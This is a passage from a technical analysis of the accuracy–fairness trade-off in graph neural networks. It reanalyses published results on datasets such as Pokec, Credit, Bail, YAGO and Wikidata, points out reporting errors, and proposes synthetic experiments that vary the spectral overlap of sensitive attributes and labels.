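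The rows for F1 and AUC also appear to be swapped. If a share p of people have a positive label, labelling everyone positive gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 87.6 percent on Credit. Sasaki reports nearly the same value, 87.5 percent, for the plain GCN, but in the AUC row. Qian and colleagues' results for Bail and Credit also have AUC and F1 in the opposite order. The figures for accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO show no sign of this error.

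### Accuracy and disparity across nine graphs

For each graph, Sasaki measured the correlation between accuracy and disparity across all combinations of method, backbone and stopping rule that finished training. A positive correlation means that more accurate models tended to have larger disparities. The table uses the corrected homophily figures and a correlation between s and y calculated from the counts of people.

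| Graph | Correlation of s and y | Links with same s | Links with same y | Accuracy and ΔSP | Accuracy and ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n, full | 0.02 | 95% | 50% | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| YAGO | 0.02 | 97% | 87% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Pokec-z, reduced | 0.03 | 96% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Pokec-n, reduced | 0.03 | 95% | 59% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Credit | 0.04 | 90% | 63% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Pokec-z, full | 0.07 | 95% | 46% | 0.05 | −0.22 |
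| Bail | 0.08 | 52% | 81% | 0.11 | −0.52 |
| DBpedia | 0.13 | 97% | 64% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Wikidata | 0.46 | 44% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The correlation between s and y poorly predicts the other values in the table. Across the graphs, its rank correlation with the strength of the link between accuracy and ΔSP is only 0.22. YAGO is the main exception to the expected pattern, with one of the lowest correlations between s and y but the strongest link between accuracy and ΔSP.

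Homophily predicts the accuracy loss somewhat better. If s and y are about equally smooth, their energy is more likely to lie at the same frequencies. The closeness of a graph's two homophily figures has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with its accuracy loss, and YAGO ranks first on both. But nine graphs are too few to rule out chance, and two signals can be equally smooth without sharing any frequencies.

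The correlation with ΔSP also depends on the performance measure. On DBpedia, it is 0.84 for accuracy but −0.25 for F1, which a classifier can raise by labelling nearly everyone positive.

### Models that barely learned the task

The results for the knowledge graphs help explain these correlations. The table covers GCN-based models, with training stopped at the best validation accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

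| Method | Wikidata | YAGO | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 67.09, 2.01 | 69.85, 24.40 | 54.85, 10.02 |
| FairGNN | 66.50, 0.22 | 66.54, 18.75 | 56.70, 13.91 |
| NIFTY | 67.81, 5.38 | 71.31, 23.08 | 59.11, 14.72 |
| FairSIN | 73.03, 21.06 | 71.14, 22.14 | 59.95, 17.97 |
| Undersampling | 72.22, 19.50 | 69.54, 23.63 | 56.72, 11.88 |
| FairDrop | 66.69, 2.03 | 61.61, 12.53 | 56.01, 7.10 |

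On Wikidata, the plain GCN has a small ΔSP even though gender and label correlate at 0.46. Its accuracy is 67.1 percent, close to the 66.8 percent of the people counted who are politicians, and its F1 matches that of a classifier that labels everyone a politician. Its ΔSP is therefore small because it gives nearly everyone the same label, and the same is true of FairGNN and FairDrop.

FairSIN and undersampling are five or six points more accurate than the GCN, and their ΔSP is about ten times as large. Both methods are meant to reduce disparity, but here they seem to have helped the model learn a task on which a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 55.7 points. Even these models did not learn the task well, since labelling every man a politician and no woman one would be right for 77.3 percent of people, more than any model in the table.

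The Wikidata results therefore match the direction the theory predicts, since accuracy and disparity rose together. They don't show how much accuracy a good classifier would lose if its disparity were removed, because no model performed well on Wikidata.

### Why a correlation across models is not a Pareto front

A correlation between accuracy and disparity includes every model, however badly trained, while a Pareto front leaves out any model that another one beats. If some models have learned a task and others give nearly everyone the same answer, accuracy and disparity will rise together, even if the best models could be made fairer without losing accuracy.

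On YAGO, accuracy and ΔSP correlate at 0.95 across the six GCN-based methods in the table, mostly because of FairDrop and FairGNN. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.76, so the more accurate methods were slightly fairer, but four methods are too few to show a pattern. If Sasaki's reported spreads are variances, as they appear to be, FairDrop's accuracy varied by about eight points between splits and its ΔSP by about ten. Its low average ΔSP probably comes from combining runs that resemble the plain GCN with runs that learned very little.

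Changing the backbone improved both accuracy and fairness. With the stopping rule that rewards fairness, FairSIN with H2GCN, a GNN designed for networks where links often join unlike nodes, reached 71.3 percent accuracy and a ΔSP of 17.8 points. It was 1.4 points more accurate than the plain GCN, and its ΔSP was 6.6 points smaller. A correlation of 0.88 across models is compatible with such an improvement, so it cannot be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer.

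The stopping rule accounts for 44 percent of the variation in accuracy on the knowledge graphs, compared with 7 percent on Pokec and 2 percent on Bail and Credit. Much of the apparent trade-off on the knowledge graphs may therefore reflect how far each model had trained.

### Why is disparity so large on YAGO?

Uneven training explains why the YAGO models differ from one another, but the best of them still have a ΔSP of around 20 points. The base rates differ by only 2.1 points, so the recorded labels cannot explain a gap this large. The plain GCN also has a ΔEO of 33.3 points, which, together with its ΔSP, implies that false positive rates differ by roughly 15 to 20 points in the same direction. The GCN is more likely to predict that people from one nationality group work in politics, government or academia, whether or not they do.

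Shared frequencies could produce this pattern. The equal-degree formula gives a mean frequency of about 0.06 for nationality and 0.26 for the label, so a GCN preserves much of both. Their correlation is a sum of products, one for each frequency. If these products are mostly positive at the lowest frequencies and negative at higher ones, they can nearly cancel in the recorded labels. A GCN that weakens the higher frequencies would shrink the negative products more than the positive ones, and its predictions would then depend on nationality.

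The features are an equally plausible cause. They describe each person's profile, and knowledge graphs may describe some nationalities in more detail than others. A classifier could then identify politicians more reliably in one group even if base rates are equal. Sasaki did not train an MLP, which ignores links and would have shown how much disparity the features alone produce.

One could check the spectral explanation directly by adding up the signed products s̃ᵢỹᵢ, starting from the lowest frequency. A full decomposition would be inconvenient because YAGO has 127,752 nodes, but nationality is so smooth that the lowest frequencies should contain most of the relevant terms. If the running total rises well above 0.02 before falling back, that would support the explanation. If it stays near 0.02 throughout, the features or the training are more likely causes.

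### A synthetic test that changes everything at once

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* uses a synthetic network with two communities of 500 nodes, one for each label. A single bias parameter, b, runs from 0 to 1. A node's sensitive attribute matches its label with probability (1 + b)/2. Each of the node's 32 features is random noise, plus 2(1 − b) if its label is positive and plus 2b if its sensitive attribute is positive.

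The link probability is always 0.04 between communities and is 0.06 + 0.1(1 − b/2) within them. The consequences are as follows.

| b | Correlation of s and y | Minimum loss for a perfect classifier under parity | Links joining the same label | Feature shift from y | Feature shift from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 points | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 points | 78% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 points | 75% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
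| 1 | 1 | 50 points | 73% | 0 | 2 |

The paper describes the two link probabilities as almost equal when b is near 1, but its formula gives 0.11 within communities and 0.04 between them. The links therefore remain informative, and the features and base rates change more. The overlap of s and y also rises from chance level to complete.

At b = 1, the sensitive attribute and the label are identical, so a classifier that selects the positive group more often has an accuracy of 50 percent plus half its ΔSP. Any method that lowers ΔSP by ten points must therefore lower accuracy by five points.

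The paper reports that its methods come closer than the unmodified model to perfect accuracy and parity when bias is high. A shorter distance from that ideal is weak evidence of a better method when bias is this high. At b = 1, a perfectly accurate classifier is at a distance of 1.00, while one that predicts the same label for everyone is at 0.50. The smallest possible distance is 0.45, for a classifier with 60 percent accuracy and a ΔSP of 20 points.

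### Changing the links while keeping the people

Qian and colleagues' edited similarity graphs come closer to isolating the effect of the graph, because only the links change. The people, features and labels stay the same, so the base rates and the correlation between s and y do too. In Credit, for example, the edit removed links between people in the larger age group who had different labels. The paper's text gives the number removed as 30,000, but its link counts imply 300,000.

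Each of the last three columns gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

| Graph | Links with same s | Links with same y | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 80% | 59% | 71.5, 36.7 | 69.8, 1.8 | 70.4, 4.8 |
| German, edited | 79% | 75% | 82.1, 24.5 | 77.5, 18.9 | 74.4, 4.3 |
| Credit, original | 96% | 74% | 73.6, 11.5 | 73.4, 4.4 | 73.5, 8.6 |
| Credit, edited | 95% | 94% | 82.6, 16.9 | 79.0, 6.8 | 75.7, 6.9 |
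| Bail, original | 52% | 78% | 84.5, 7.4 | 84.5, 7.3 | 77.7, 5.0 |
| Bail, edited | 65% | 78% | 92.2, 10.0 | 91.6, 9.3 | 80.5, 5.4 |

FairGNN's loss of accuracy rose from 1.7 to 4.6 points on German and from 0.2 to 3.6 on Credit. NIFTY's rose from 1.1 to 7.7 points on German and from almost nothing to 6.9 on Credit. Base rates were fixed, so these increases are the best published evidence that the graph affects the measured loss. On both graphs, the sensitive attribute stayed about as smooth as before and the label became smoother, so their energy probably moved closer together in the spectrum.

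However, there is a simpler explanation. The edits used the labels to choose links, and they raised the GCN's accuracy by nine to eleven points on these two graphs. A fairness method that disturbs the links would lose some of that gain regardless of which frequencies the sensitive attribute occupied. Bail should be a better test, because the label's homophily stayed at 78 percent while race became smoother. NIFTY's loss there rose from 6.8 to 11.7 points and FairGNN's from zero to 0.6, but the GCN's accuracy also rose by almost eight points, so the same objection applies.

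### Varying overlap with the base rate gap fixed

No published experiment changes the overlap while keeping both the base rate gap and the usefulness of the links constant. Qian and colleagues' Syn-1 and Syn-2 differ in their base rates, features and links. Pokec offers a natural comparison, because *FairSample* finds more links within regions than between them, but more links between men and women than within either gender. Using gender instead of region as the sensitive attribute s therefore moves s from the low end of the spectrum to a mean frequency above 1, without changing the graph or the label. But the base rate gap between men and women may differ from the gap between regions.

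A synthetic version can avoid this problem by moving the sensitive attribute instead of the label. The versions below adapt the earlier networks of four equal blocks, with 16 friends per user. In each one, 12 of the 16 friends share the user's label, and only the number who share the user's region changes.

| Share both | Share region only | Share label only | Share neither | Region frequency | Label frequency |
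|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In all four networks, the base rate gap and the correlation of s and y are zero, and the features can come from the same distribution. A filter that removes the frequency of region should preserve the label in three of the networks and erase it in the one where both signals have frequency 0.5. Projection should preserve the label in all four. Adversarial training, resampling and undersampling are more interesting to test because there is no firm theoretical prediction for them. If they also lose the most accuracy where the frequencies coincide, then overlap limits other methods as well as filters.

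Researchers should compare the methods at a fixed ΔSP, such as two points, because a method that removes less disparity will usually seem to lose less accuracy. They should also train an MLP and a plain GCN on every network, with test sets large enough to measure a two-point gap.

The same design could then use blocks containing 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent of users, with the friendships adjusted to match. This creates a base rate gap of 20 points and a correlation of 0.2, so the overlap can no longer fall below 0.2. Parity would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by ten points in every such network, and any further differences in accuracy loss between the networks would show how much overlap adds to that loss.
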